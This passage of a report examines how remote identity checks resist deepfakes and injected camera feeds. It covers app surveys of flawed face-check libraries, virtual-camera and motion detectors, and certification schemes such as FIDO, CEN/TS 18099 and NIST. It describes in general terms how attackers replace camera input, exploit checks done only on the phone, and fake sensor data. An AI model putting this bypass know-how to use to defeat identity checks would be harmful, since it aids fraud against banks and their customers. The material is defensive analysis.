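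Defences against the method can look for a false camera, an altered phone or changes to the app's code. Defences against the instrument can look for a reused recording or the flaws that face-swapping software leaves, or ask for random movements. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* proposes a defence of this second type, which uses the person's registered picture when it examines the video.

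Either defence can stop an attack by itself. A flawless deepfake fails if the software recognises that no camera took it, and a perfectly disguised false camera fails if the face it shows is obviously fake. A good result against one part of an attack is therefore not evidence of a good result against the other. A deepfake detector may never have been tested against a hidden injection method, and a false-camera detector doesn't examine the face at all.

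Using both defences should help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose a bank's defence against injection methods misses 10% of attacks and its deepfake detector misses 20%. If the misses are independent, only 2% of attacks pass both (0.10 × 0.20). But attackers who are good at hiding a false camera may also make the best deepfakes. In the worst case, every attack that passes the first defence also passes the second, and 10% get through. A vendor that multiplies its two miss rates assumes the misses are independent, and may understate how many attacks get through.

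"Injection attack detection" (IAD) generally means software that judges whether the media came from a genuine camera during the session, but its scope varies. Carta uses the term for defences against both methods and instruments. Allgrove emphasises the instrument, saying that IAD differs from ordinary security testing because it uses biometric data to recognise injected media, although he also wants systems to defend against both. A bank buying "IAD" should ask whether it covers methods, instruments or both.

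### Two surveys of phone apps

Zhang and colleagues ran the first large survey of how phone apps handle these problems. In May 2021 they collected 43,422 popular Android apps, 12,503 from Google Play and 30,919 from the app store of Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker. They searched the apps' code and privacy policies for signs of face verification and checked 100 randomly chosen candidates by hand. Of these, 89 had a working face check, six had one that the researchers couldn't reach, and five used the software for something else, such as improving photographs.

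After filtering out apps of this last kind, they counted 2,213 with face verification, or 5.1% of the total. The share was 6.9% in Xiaomi's store but 0.6% on Google Play, so the survey mostly describes Chinese apps. The apps with face verification averaged 38 million downloads.

Most developers use a face-check library, a ready-made component from a specialist company, instead of writing their own. Fourteen libraries accounted for 95% of the apps, so a flaw in one can affect hundreds of apps. The common libraries on Google Play included those of Jumio and FaceTec, so the findings are not limited to Chinese vendors.

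The researchers analysed more than 80 apps that used these libraries and found that all of them were vulnerable to at least one of four types of attack. The table shows the design flaw behind each type and how many of the 12 well-known apps they examined in detail were exposed.

| Design flaw | Apps exposed, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| The pictures may not come from the phone's camera | 12 |
| The face that passes liveness detection may not be the face that the server compares | 8 |
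| The phone can switch the session to an easier liveness check | 4 |
| Only the phone checks liveness | 1 |

The first flaw is nearly unavoidable on an ordinary phone. Most phones had no hardware that could guarantee a picture came from the lens, and Zhang and colleagues say that all 12 apps were exposed in theory if an attacker could make a good enough video. The finding that every app was vulnerable is therefore partly a restatement of the untrusted-device problem, and doesn't mean that 80 developers all made careless mistakes.

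The other three flaws were avoidable and more surprising. They usually let an attacker succeed with one photograph of the victim and an account identifier, such as a phone number. A bank with an excellent deepfake detector could still have been exposed, because the attack didn't need a deepfake.

All three come from letting the phone decide something that the server should decide or confirm. Sending every video to a server takes a lot of computing power and raises privacy concerns, so most libraries ran a first liveness check on the phone. That is a sensible way to filter out obvious failures, but some libraries relied on it too heavily and omitted the server's own check. About half the apps had no way to confirm that the data stayed consistent between the phone and the server.

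Many apps also checked whether someone had altered the phone or the app. The researchers bypassed these checks in every app they tested.

A second survey, *Living a Lie* (2024), looked for design flaws that let attackers succeed without deepfakes. It analysed 18 face-recognition libraries and found security problems in more than half, mostly related to liveness detection. The researchers then scanned 18,096 apps from one app store and found 802 that used a library they recognised. These apps had over 100 million downloads in total, and about 40% of the apps were affected.

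Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong found 11 flawed libraries and around 300 apps that contained one of them (CUHK, 2023). An attacker could get past the flawed libraries with static photographs. The university's first recommendation to developers was to run liveness detection on a server where possible and never to trust results from the phone.

One survey found 100% of tested apps vulnerable and the other about 40%, but they measured different things. Zhang and colleagues tested individual apps and counted camera replacement as a vulnerability, which nearly any app is exposed to. *Living a Lie* counted apps that contained a library with a known design flaw. Its 40% is the better guide to how common avoidable mistakes were, though it may be somewhat too high because an app can contain a library without using it for verification. Zhang and colleagues found five such cases in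 their sample of 100.

### What the vendors fixed

Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to the companies and to China's national vulnerability database, which created 14 entries. By the time the paper came out, the companies had fixed all the vulnerabilities it mentions.

WeChat, a Chinese messaging and payments app, needed three attempts. It first made the server check that all the pictures and video from a session showed the same face, but the researchers got past this because the server still had no strong liveness check of its own. WeChat then added one with a random element, which was expensive to run for so many users, and the researchers found a way to reduce the randomness. On its third attempt, it strengthened the server's check again and added other risk assessments, including one for abnormal use of the verification system.

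After that, the researchers judged these attacks very hard to carry out, though they thought a well-made video and modified camera hardware could still defeat the check in theory. Each of the first two fixes addressed the reported attack but left a closely related one open. A vendor that fixes a reported flaw without inviting the finder to test again may therefore wrongly believe it is safe. Alibaba, Baidu and FaceTec did invite the team back.

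WeChat's repairs also protected people who had never used its face check directly, because some of the services that run inside WeChat rely on it to verify their users. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier count of more than 3.8 million services running inside WeChat, though only some of them would need to know who a user is.

Most of the companies combined stronger checks, filters for suspicious requests and, for sensitive actions, a second proof of identity such as a texted code. They seldom adopted the more fundamental fix, capturing and processing the picture in protected hardware, because most phones didn't support it.

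These results describe apps from 2021 and libraries from 2023 or earlier. There seems to be no comparable public survey from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how many current apps have the same flaws. The flaws are now well known and large vendors have had several years to correct them, so smaller vendors and apps with outdated libraries are more likely to still have them.

### Looking for a false camera

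A virtual camera is a program that a phone or computer treats as a camera. The webcam add-ons in the US Treasury's warning to banks appear to be virtual cameras. Detecting a virtual camera is a defence against how the video is delivered, so it should work equally well against an old recording or a new deepfake.

*Virtual camera detection* (2025), by Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues at Verigram, a verification vendor in Kazakhstan, describes a detector for checks that run in a web browser. It tests how the camera behaves and ignores the picture. The web page requests changes to the camera's settings, then records what the camera reports, what it actually does and how long it takes. A physical camera has to adjust its hardware, whereas a virtual one only runs software, so the two often respond differently.

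No single response identifies a virtual camera, because responses also vary widely across phones, browsers and real cameras. The researchers therefore trained machine-learning models on the combined responses. The data covered 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and the researchers kept a fifth of it for the final test.

The table shows the error rates at three thresholds. The last two columns apply these rates to the bank from earlier examples, with 99,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 attackers, assuming everyone uses a browser and every attacker uses a virtual camera.

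| Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users refused (BPCER) | Attackers who pass | Genuine people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% | 100 | About 14,500 |
| 1% | 68.3% | 10 | About 67,600 |
| 0.1% | 91.7% | 1 | About 90,800 |

The detector does better than chance. A program that refused 90% of sessions at random would also accept 10% of attacks, but it would refuse 90% of genuine users instead of 14.6%. Even so, no bank could use the detector on its own. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say the first setting offers good usability, which is hard to accept when it refuses about one genuine user in seven.

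They have a better argument for using the detector as one of several checks, with a lenient threshold and other software to catch the attacks it misses. A bank could also give suspicious sessions an extra check instead of refusing them. At the first setting, about 14,500 honest people would face that extra check but could still open an account.

The strictest row of the table is unreliable. A fifth of the attacks is about 560, so an APCER of 0.1% corresponds to roughly half an attack. The researchers say training on a larger dataset noticeably improved the results, but they don't give figures.

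Attacks and genuine sessions also tended to come from different kinds of device. Of the 234 Linux sessions, 225 were attacks, while about 95% of Android sessions were genuine. The model's listed inputs don't include the name of the operating system, but cameras respond differently on different systems, so the model may partly have learned to recognise Linux instead of virtual cameras. If so, it would do worse against attackers on phones and would wrongly suspect honest Linux users. Separate error rates for each system would settle this, but the paper doesn't include them.

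The study covers only virtual cameras. An attacker who replaces a real camera's pictures after they are taken would leave the camera's responses unchanged. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues say other security measures have to address this attack.

### Looking at how the phone moves

People can't hold a phone perfectly still. They also tend to move it in a similar way when they take a selfie, raising it towards vertical, holding it steady for about a second after the capture and then tilting it back. The phone's motion sensors record these movements without the user having to do anything extra. If a video is sent from a phone lying on a table, or from a computer emulating a phone, the sensor data might not show the expected movement.

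*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* tests this idea. Researchers from the Finnish company Candour and the University of Oulu modified a commercial verification app to record motion, then used it to record 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 people. They trained detectors only on genuine captures, so that the detectors would flag anything unusual.

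The researchers made three kinds of stand-in for injection attacks rather than carrying out real ones. In the first, the phone rested on a table or mount while another device displayed a face to its camera. In the second, someone held the phone in front of another screen. In the third, the researchers shifted the recorded moment of the selfie in genuine recordings by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate a video that doesn't match the timing of the phone's movement.

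The table shows results for two of the detectors. The first had the lowest average error on the stand-ins and rejected 2.4% of genuine captures, while the second rejected none.

| Stand-in for an attack | Recordings | Accepted by the first detector | Accepted by the second detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Phone held in front of a screen | 11 | 18% | 64% |
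| Selfie time shifted | 18 | 78% | 68% |

Both detectors rejected all six recordings from a stationary phone, but with so few recordings, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be as high as 40%. The first two stand-ins are really presentation attacks, since a camera filmed a screen. The stand-in for an out-of-step injected video was the hardest to detect, and most of those recordings passed.

The study reports an overall acceptance rate of 32% for the first detector, which is the unweighted average of its three rows. The detector accepted 16 of the 35 recordings, or 46%. Neither figure would help a bank much, because the acceptance rate depends almost entirely on the kind of attack.

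Each person made their genuine captures in a single session, sitting down and using the same model of phone. Someone who is walking, lying in bed or using a much heavier phone would move it differently, and the detector might reject them. The researchers list these limits and present motion only as supporting evidence.

In *A-Live*, Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026) report much lower error rates for a related method. They work for Aerendir, which developed the product they tested. The product checks one second of data for tiny involuntary muscle movements in a hand holding a phone. In 61,000 trials on Android devices under automated control, it wrongly detected a human nine times, a rate of 0.015%. In 40,000 trials on Apple devices, it made no such errors. It wrongly rejected 21 of 5,500 trials with real people, or about 0.4%.

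Most of these trials were probably easy, because the automated devices were in commercial test centres, where companies run apps remotely on large numbers of phones, and presumably nobody was holding them. Gharib and colleagues also built a motorised platform to imitate human movement. The software rejected every attempt, but the paper doesn't give the number of attempts or include a test with injected video or false sensor data.

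A low error rate on this test shows that the software can tell whether a person is holding the phone, but not that the video came from the phone's camera. An attacker who holds a modified phone in the normal way while it sends a deepfake should pass, because the hand is real. The method could still help against someone who runs hundreds of phones at once, because injection loses some of the advantage in scale that Allgrove described if each application needs a human hand.

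### Can an attacker falsify these signals too?

In principle, an attacker who controls the device can change anything it reports. For some signals, attackers or researchers have already done so. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues considered using the name each camera reports, which sometimes reveals a virtual camera. They rejected this because in most of the attack sessions the name was missing or disguised, often as an ordinary label such as "front" or "back". The software behind about three-quarters of the attacks remained unidentified.

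The camera's responses to requests are harder to fake than its name. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues accept that an attacker could manipulate these responses, but think the effort and expertise required would probably exceed the benefit. That may be right for someone who wants to open one account, but it is less convincing if one skilled person can do the work and sell it to others, as OnlyFake's operator did with document templates. Allgrove mentioned several online communities that share information about injection attacks, including one with 45,000 users.

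Motion data has a different weakness, because an attacker may not need to falsify it. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* acknowledges that software on a modified phone can replace the video and leave the real motion data untouched. The study excludes such attacks, along with those that forge both the video and the motion data. It also cites earlier work that supplied false motion data to Android apps without modifying the operating system, although some of the methods used no longer work.

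ID Tech Wire's *Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video* (2026) describes a toolkit that researchers at the news site Cybernews documented in August 2026. The toolkit works on the device instead of inside the verification app, so the fake video looks like an ordinary capture. According to ID Tech Wire, it can also falsify the phone's hardware details and location. An app that checks these details to decide whether to trust the phone could therefore receive false data along with the fake video.

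The Cybernews researchers found no evidence that criminals were using the toolkit widely. It combines false video with false device information, but its existence doesn't show how often the combination defeats a well-designed check. The toolkit runs only on phones whose owners have removed the built-in restrictions, so defenders can also check for that change. Attackers can try to hide it, and Zhang and colleagues' experience with checks for altered phones suggests that in 2021 skilled attackers could often succeed.

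NIST's guidelines reflect this uncertainty. They require providers to use technical controls that "increase confidence" that a genuine sensor produced the media, such as checks for virtual cameras and altered phones. This requirement is modest and probably realistic. The guidelines also require providers to analyse the media for signs of forgery, and recommend device attestation, in which a phone supplies cryptographic evidence that nobody has altered it.

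Signals that an attacker can fake can still be worth collecting. An attacker who fakes the camera's responses, the motion data and the location has to make them agree with each other and with the video, and any mistake could expose the attack. But none of these detection studies tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked and tried to defeat it. Their error rates apply to attackers who had not yet adapted, and attackers will have a reason to adapt once a detector is widely used.

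## What does a certificate test, and what does it leave out?

A certificate for an identity check shows that a laboratory attacked one version of a product, at one setting, with a limited set of methods, and that few or none of the attacks worked. This is useful information because many products on sale would fail such a test. But each certificate covers only part of the check. A product with an excellent result against photographs and masks may never have been tested against injected video. A product that accepts 2% of attacks could also block all 150 attempts in a test and get a perfect score.

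### The main schemes

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard that defines APCER and IAPAR, describes how to test liveness detection and report the results, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The laboratory, or the scheme it works for, chooses the attack instruments, the number of attempts and the pass mark, so a vendor claiming to have "passed ISO 30107-3" could have passed an easy test or a hard one. The testing laboratory iBeta grades its tests by level. Its head of biometrics sales thinks many people now regard Level 3 as the new Level 2, according to *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a Biometric Update article that iBeta sponsored. A buyer should ask for the level, the instruments and the counts as well as the name of the standard.

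The FIDO Alliance, an association of more than 250 organisations that promotes alternatives to passwords, runs certification programmes with fixed limits for faces and documents. Europe has a specification for injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. The table compares the schemes, and its entries for documents and injection are based on drafts.

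| Scheme | What the laboratory tests | Attacks | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Liveness detection, alone or with face comparison | The laboratory or scheme chooses | The laboratory or scheme chooses |
| FIDO face programme | Liveness detection and face comparison together | 14 kinds of attack instrument, tried on 15 people | IAPAR of at most 7% for each kind and under 4% overall |
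| FIDO document programme (draft) | Document validation | At least 10 forged images for each type of document | DFAR and DFRR under 10%, after allowing for chance |
| ISO/IEC 25456 (draft), Level 2 | Injection attack detection, alone or with face comparison | At least 10 kinds of attack instrument and 2 injection methods | No repeatable attack below a set difficulty |

### FIDO's face programme

Under the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the laboratory collects pictures of 15 people and then tries to impersonate them. It uses six kinds of attack instrument from an easier level (A) and eight from a harder one (B). Both levels include deepfake videos, but the laboratory plays them in front of the camera. The programme concentrates on attacks that need little expertise, so a certificate is weak evidence that a system would detect an expensive, custom-made mask.

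The 7% limit applies to each try, so it is a poor guide to how many attackers eventually succeed. FIDO's rules allow an applicant up to five tries in live use, and recommend that the laboratory turn off this cap on tries during tests. If a product accepts 7% of attacks and every try is independent, about 30% of attackers who try five times will get in (1 − 0.93⁵).

The programme also limits how many genuine users the product can refuse, counting failures to take a usable picture as refusals. The measured rate plus a margin for chance must be below 7%, or below 5% for the higher of the programme's two levels when the portrait comes from the document's chip. The margin is fairly generous because FIDO calculates it at 80% confidence instead of the more usual 95%. If the product refuses none of 25 people, FIDO calculates that the true rate is below 6.4%, which meets the 7% limit. At 95% confidence,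 the same result would allow a rate of about 11%, which would fail.

FIDO doesn't require laboratories to test every environment that makes refusals more common. This could matter a great deal to customers, because Howard and colleagues found that poor light can greatly increase the refusal rate.

Level 1 certification requires a tested false match rate below 1% for people who aren't trying to deceive the system. NIST's limit is 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times stricter. To cover the difference, FIDO requires the vendor to claim a rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and support the claim with its own data. The laboratory checks that the vendor followed the rules and that the claim is consistent with the laboratory's own results. But in its certification policy, the FIDO Alliance (2024) tells laboratories to treat these claims as checklist items and doesn't expect a comprehensive analysis.

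The FIDO Alliance publishes the results for certified products, including these two Level 1 certificates. Researchers at Candour, a Finnish company, studied how people move their phones during a selfie.

| Product | Attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Genuine users refused | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| iProov Dynamic Liveness | 0.00% | 0.14% | 0.021% |
| Candour-Biometrics | 1.76% | 4.40% | 0.00% |

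The counts behind these percentages seem to be small. A test needs at least 25 genuine volunteers, each completing ten transactions, for a minimum of 250 transactions. Candour's 4.40% is exactly 11 refusals in 250. iProov's figures would fit a test of 70 people, with one refusal in 700 transactions and one false match among 4,830 pairings of one person's selfie with someone else's document.

If so, all of iProov's false matches came from a single pair of people, and its false match rate was still twice what NIST allows. A test of this size can't show whether either product meets a limit of 1 in 10,000.

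### What a perfect score can prove

Suppose a laboratory tries one kind of mask ten times on each of 15 people, or 150 times in all, and the product refuses every attempt. The true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If the product accepts a share *p* of such attacks, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is:

(1 − p)¹⁵⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1.98%. The laboratory can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 2%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. The table shows the result for other numbers of attempts.

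| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 150 | 2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

If the product accepted 2% of attacks, the bank with 1,000 attackers would open 20 false accounts, even though the product had accepted none in the laboratory.

The calculation assumes that all 150 attempts are independent, which is doubtful. If the software detects a mask of one person once, it will probably do so the next nine times. FIDO allows for a similar problem in its own calculation for genuine users, counting 25 people who each complete ten transactions as 25 observations, not 250. The same cautious approach would count the attacks as 15 observations and raise the upper limit from 2% to 18%. The right limit lies somewhere between the two, depending on how much the results vary from person to person.

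A product can pass even if ten of 150 attack attempts succeed, because FIDO's limit is 7%. Even if the attempts are independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

These limits apply only to the kind of mask the laboratory used. If a new kind appears next year, 150 failures with the old one provide no upper limit for the new one. More attempts with the old mask wouldn't help, so a laboratory with a fixed budget may learn more from testing more instruments than from repeating the same few.

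### Certificates for documents

FIDO also certifies software that judges whether documents are authentic. Veriff (2026), a verification vendor, announced in April 2026 that it was among the first companies to receive this certificate. FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) is a draft of the programme's next set of rules. It gives 10% limits on DFAR and DFRR as examples, which the working group still has to settle.

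In the main test, the laboratory submits image files directly to the vendor's software. The test requires at least ten genuine and ten forged images for each type of document. The forgeries range from simple ones, such as a card with a new portrait glued on, to expert copies that imitate the security features. At least 30% of the forgeries must come from the easiest level (A), 30% from the middle level (B) and 10% from the expert level (C). Level D, which covers forgeries by states and large criminal organisations, is out of scope.

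Because the laboratory submits files, this test covers the kind of picture OnlyFake sold, which the DHS test apparently didn't cover. But the FIDO images must be sharp, uncompressed or losslessly compressed, and free of glare and damage, unless the laboratory deliberately blurs a forgery to hide its flaws. Real applicants send worse pictures. A second test partly makes up for this by having volunteers photograph their own documents with ordinary devices in home or office lighting. The laboratory also presents at least one physical forgery five times, and the software must never accept it.

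FIDO's draft uses the same 10% limit as NIST but applies it more strictly, requiring the upper end of a 95% confidence interval to be below 10%. In a test with 100 forged images, a system could accept about five under FIDO's draft, calculated with the usual formula, and ten under NIST's limit. The draft also applies the limit separately to each method of forgery.

But it doesn't apply the limit separately to each type of document. Suppose a product claims to recognise 50 types and the laboratory uses ten forgeries of each. The software could accept all the forgeries of two countries' cards and none of the others. Its overall DFAR would be 20 out of 500, or 4%, and it could pass if those 20 forgeries involved enough different methods. A bank with many customers from one of those countries would then have bought a certified product that missed every test forgery of their cards. The laboratory's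 report includes the number of documents tested for each type, but its DFAR figures are for levels of forgery, so the bank should ask for results by country as well. Even those results would be rough, because a product that accepts none of ten forgeries could still have a true DFAR of 26% for that type.

NIST and FIDO also calculate DFAR differently. Suppose a laboratory submits 100 forgeries, and the software can't process 20 of them and accepts 9. NIST leaves out the 20, so the DFAR is 9 out of 80, or 11.25%, which is over NIST's limit. FIDO's image test counts the 20 as correct rejections, so the DFAR is 9%, and a vendor could truthfully report either number.

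The most important exclusion concerns copies of real documents. In the image test, a scan or photograph of a genuine passport counts as genuine. The draft also puts replayed images of stolen genuine documents out of scope. The man who opened accounts at ABN AMRO had collected copies of this kind. Software could pass the image test even if it could not tell such a copy from a picture taken by the document's owner during the application. The rules for the physical test require laboratories to test photocopies and printouts as forgeries, but they also let a laboratory use a single forgery of any kind, so a product may be tested on very few such copies.

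Finally, the programme tests only automated decisions. Many vendors send doubtful documents to human reviewers, which could make the product a bank buys more accurate than the certified software, or less accurate if the reviewers are hurried.

### Certificates for injection attacks

Standards for injection testing are several years behind those for masks and photographs. By April 2025, cybersecurity agencies in France, Germany and Spain had recognised that injection was feasible, but no international standard covered it, according to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), the first working draft of ISO/IEC 25456. The draft also mentions ETSI TS 119 461, a European specification with policy and security requirements for identity verification services.

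CEN/TS 18099, which Carta edited, came out in 2024 and is the basis for the international standard. A new edition was approved in February 2026. The Swedish standards institute's catalogue entry for it, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (SIS, 2026), doesn't list any changes. The new edition's scope is almost word for word the one the international project started with, so the exclusions have probably stayed the same.

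iBeta began selling tests against the European specification in 2026. Its standards expert, David Yambay, said that vendors are interested partly because Europe is moving towards a date by which such testing will be mandatory. Publication of the international version is planned for 2027. Yambay said that many details were still under discussion, so the figures in the 2025 draft may change.

Under the draft, evaluators look for one attack that works, whereas FIDO's face programme measures the percentage of attacks that succeed. If an attack succeeds once and the evaluators can then reproduce it, they have found a vulnerability. The product fails if that attack's difficulty rating is at or below the level of the test.

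| Level | Minimum attack instruments | Minimum injection methods | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Basic) | None | None | 2–3, or the vendor assesses itself |
| 2 (Substantial) | 10 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 (High) | 15 | 3 | At least 30 |

A Level 1 result may therefore involve no attacks. At the other two levels, evaluators must include some attacks that are not in the security target, a document that describes the product and the threats it should resist. This is a useful safeguard because the vendor may have written that document.

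Evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside information and equipment it needs, how hard it is to get access to the product and to the victim's picture, and any human supervision. They do this once for developing the attack and once for repeating it. A total of 40 or more is "High", and a product can pass Level 2 even if an attack with this rating succeeds. The draft calls the remaining weakness a "residual risk".

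The example below applies the draft's points to an invented attack, first when its developers must carry it out themselves and then after they have turned it into a product anyone can use.

| | Developers repeat it | Anyone can repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Development: over 25 days, several kinds of expert, sensitive information, specially made equipment | 25 | 25 |
| Repetition: time | 6 | 3 |
| Repetition: expertise | 4 | 0 |
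| Repetition: equipment | 6 | 0 |
| Repetition: access to the product | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 43 (High) | 28 (Enhanced basic) |
| Level 2 result | Pass | Fail |

The same identity check would pass in the first column and fail in the second. The draft notes that an attack's level can change over time, and Yambay considers this an advantage because the scoring adapts as technology improves. That is true for new tests, but it also means that a certified product's result can become outdated without any change to the software. OnlyFake showed how quickly a skilled person's work can become something customers order on a website.

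The draft also recommends that products refuse no more than 15% of genuine users. Evaluators measure this rate with at least 300 genuine transactions. The limit is very loose, since at 15% the bank would turn away 14,850 of its 99,000 honest applicants. Verigram's virtual camera detector, which refused 14.6% of genuine users at its most lenient published setting, would just meet it. The detector would probably still fail Level 2, because it let through 10% of attacks at that setting and evaluators need only one repeatable attack to fail a product.

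A pass at Level 2 or 3 doesn't necessarily show that the product can recognise a deepfake. If the evaluators can't find a way to inject anything in the time available, they don't need to prepare any false media. The product then passes solely on its defences against injection, and the test doesn't show what would happen if an attacker got around them. Similarly, Yambay said that iBeta isn't concerned with which part of the system stops an attack, as long as something does. This is reasonable for a complete app, but a bank that buys only the vendor's face software and builds its own app around it may not get the part that stopped the attacks.

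The results may not be public either. The draft intends the evaluation report for publication but lets the vendor keep it private.

### What NIST requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in July 2025, set requirements for organisations that check identities. US federal agencies have to follow them, while banks and AI companies can choose to. The table shows the guidelines' limits and what they would mean for the bank with 99,000 genuine applicants and 1,000 attackers. It assumes that a product only just meets each limit and that every attacker uses the method in question.

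| Measure | NIST's limit | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 attackers pass |
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | 1 in 100 | 990 genuine applicants refused |
| Impostor attacks accepted (IAPAR) | Below 7% | Just under 70 attackers pass |
| Forged documents accepted (DFAR) | 10% | 100 attackers pass |
| Genuine documents refused (DFRR) | 10% | 9,900 genuine applicants refused |
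| Genuine users refused by liveness detection (BPCER) | None | |
| Injection attacks accepted | None | |

The document limits are much looser than those for face comparison, perhaps because NIST considered what products could achieve. Even so, only one of the seven systems in the latest DHS test met both document limits. If face comparison and document validation were both at their limits and made independent errors, they would refuse 10.9% of genuine applicants, or about 10,800 people.

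Setting no limit on BPCER is a weakness because a provider can reach a low IAPAR by refusing more people. FIDO avoids this by limiting refusals for the face check as a whole.

For injection attacks, NIST requires controls but sets no minimum level of performance. Providers have to test their image analysis software against whatever false and genuine media are available, record how often it misses each kind of attack, and give those figures to client organisations that ask for them. The guidelines don't require providers to publish the figures, so a bank should ask. Without a pass mark, two providers could both meet the requirement while one stops far more attacks than the other. The lack of a pass mark is understandable, because the international test method is still a draft and a number based on a poor method could create false confidence.

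NIST requires providers to have independent organisations test their face comparison and liveness detection periodically, but only recommends independent tests for document validation. This seems the wrong way round, given that five of the seven document systems in the DHS test accepted too many forgeries. Providers must publish the results in both cases, though a summary can be enough for biometrics.

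NIST goes further than most schemes in limiting differences between groups. It allows a system's error rates for people of any sex, age group or skin tone to be at most 25% higher than for the whole population. If a system fails to match 0.6% of all users, for example, it can fail to match at most 0.75% of any group. Detecting a difference that small would take tens of thousands of transactions from each group. FIDO's optional test of group differences uses groups of at least 50 people and sets a fixed limit of 6% on refusals.

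The guidelines also require providers to assess how well the technology performs with their own users' devices, documents and conditions. A certificate leaves this out because a laboratory can't know how every customer will use the product. The assessment costs more than showing a client a certificate, so some providers may do it badly.

### What falls outside a certificate

A related ISO/IEC standard identifies nine points where someone could attack a biometric system. The 30107 series covers only the first, where a person presents something to the camera, and CEN/TS 18099 covers only the second, where an attacker replaces the picture after capture. A vendor needs both kinds of test, and ordinary security testing for the other seven points.

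In Li and colleagues' 2022 study, a German vendor's service accepted most of the deepfakes that the researchers submitted as files, although the vendor had passed tests under the ISO/IEC standard for liveness detection. Those tests never included submitted files, so the laboratory may have carried them out properly. A customer who took the result as general protection against deepfakes would have been badly wrong.

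FIDO's face certificate could cause the same misunderstanding, because its test includes deepfakes, but only those shown to a camera. For injection, the laboratory checks the vendor's written description of its protections, and no one has to try an attack. FIDO says future versions may include break-in attempts by the laboratory.

The European specification for injection attacks excludes presentation attacks and cryptographic mechanisms such as secure elements, the protected chips that store a device's keys. Some of the strongest defences against injection depend on cryptography, so a vendor that relies on them needs a separate security evaluation. The specification also excludes false media that the software rejects for poor quality.

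A FIDO certificate names the version that the laboratory tested and, according to the 2024 policy, lasts three years. The one that FIDO Alliance (2024) issued to iProov in July 2024 lasts three and a half years, until January 2028. Face-swapping software can improve a great deal in that time, and vendors update their own software often. For biometric components in login devices, FIDO lets a vendor justify a minor software change in writing. After a major change, the laboratory can retest the software on recordings from the original test. This shows whether the update made the product worse at stopping the old attacks, but the recordings can't include attacks invented since.

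The vendor chooses the threshold before a FIDO test and can't change it during the test. If a bank later lowers the threshold because too many customers complain, the certified IAPAR no longer applies to its system. FIDO requires a separate evaluation for each setting that a vendor wants to certify, so a bank that might change the threshold should look for a product with results at more than one.

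Most certificates also cover only one component. A bank might combine certified face software from one company with certified document software from another, and find that the document software's pictures are too small or blurred for the face software. FIDO's face test avoids much of this problem by requiring a document photograph with at least 90 pixels between the eyes. The poor results SAIC cites for combinations of products suggest that buyers should test the whole identity check.

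### The case for certification

Many of the people who praise certification benefit from it. When the FIDO Alliance launched the face programme in 2024, iProov's chief executive, Andrew Bud, said that independent certification creates a "much-needed quality benchmark". iProov holds a certificate it can advertise, and one of its representatives is among the editors of the current requirements. FIDO's chief executive told IT Brew that certification gives buyers added assurance that a vendor "is performing well". Vendors normally help write technical standards because they have much of the expertise, but their involvement could lead to limits that most of them can meet.

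The better argument for certification is that a test with 150 attempts is good at identifying bad products, even though it can't distinguish a very good one from an excellent one. If the attempts are independent, a product that truly accepts 15% of one kind of attack has about a 1 in 700 chance of staying within FIDO's 7% limit. For a product that accepts 10%, the chance is about 1 in 9, and the product also has to pass with 13 other kinds of instrument. FIDO expects vendors to aim for rates much lower than the limit, because a product right at the limit could easily fail by chance.

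Most of the passive liveness systems in the latest DHS test accepted too many attacks, and a buyer would have had trouble telling which ones from the vendors' advertising. A bank that required a suitable certificate would at least avoid the worst of them.

Certification also produces more trustworthy numbers than a vendor's own tests. In FIDO's programmes, the laboratory has sole control of the product during testing, and the alliance approves the test plan in advance. In document tests, the vendor can't see the test images. Every product faces the same number and level of attacks, so a buyer can compare iProov's 0% with Candour's 1.76%. However, different laboratories tested the two products, and one may have made its attack instruments more skilfully than the other.

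A fixed set of attacks makes results easier to compare, but it lets vendors prepare for the test. NIST left some attacks unnamed in its 2023 liveness test partly for this reason. The injection draft gives evaluators more freedom to choose their attacks, so its test should be harder to prepare for, but the results will depend more on who does the testing. A skilled team could fail a product that a less skilled team would pass, and a vendor that can choose its laboratory has a reason to choose the less skilled team.

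## Which defences do not depend on spotting a fake, and whom do they shut out?

Software that checks pictures must distinguish a genuine face or card from a good imitation, and imitations keep improving. A bank can instead ask for something that is hard to produce without the real document, phone or address. For example, someone with a perfect picture of a passport still lacks the secret key that the issuing state uses to sign the data in its chip. The table shows four defences of this kind. None fully proves that the applicant is the person named, and each shuts out some honest people.

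| Defence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a document's chip | The issuing state signed these details and this portrait | A thief with the document, or a false portrait that the state accepted |
| Signed digital credential | An issuer signed these details, and the applicant can unlock the phone that holds them | A coerced or deceived holder, a shared PIN, or fraud at issuance |
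| Device attestation | The phone and the app are in an approved state | Who is using the phone, and what is in front of its camera |
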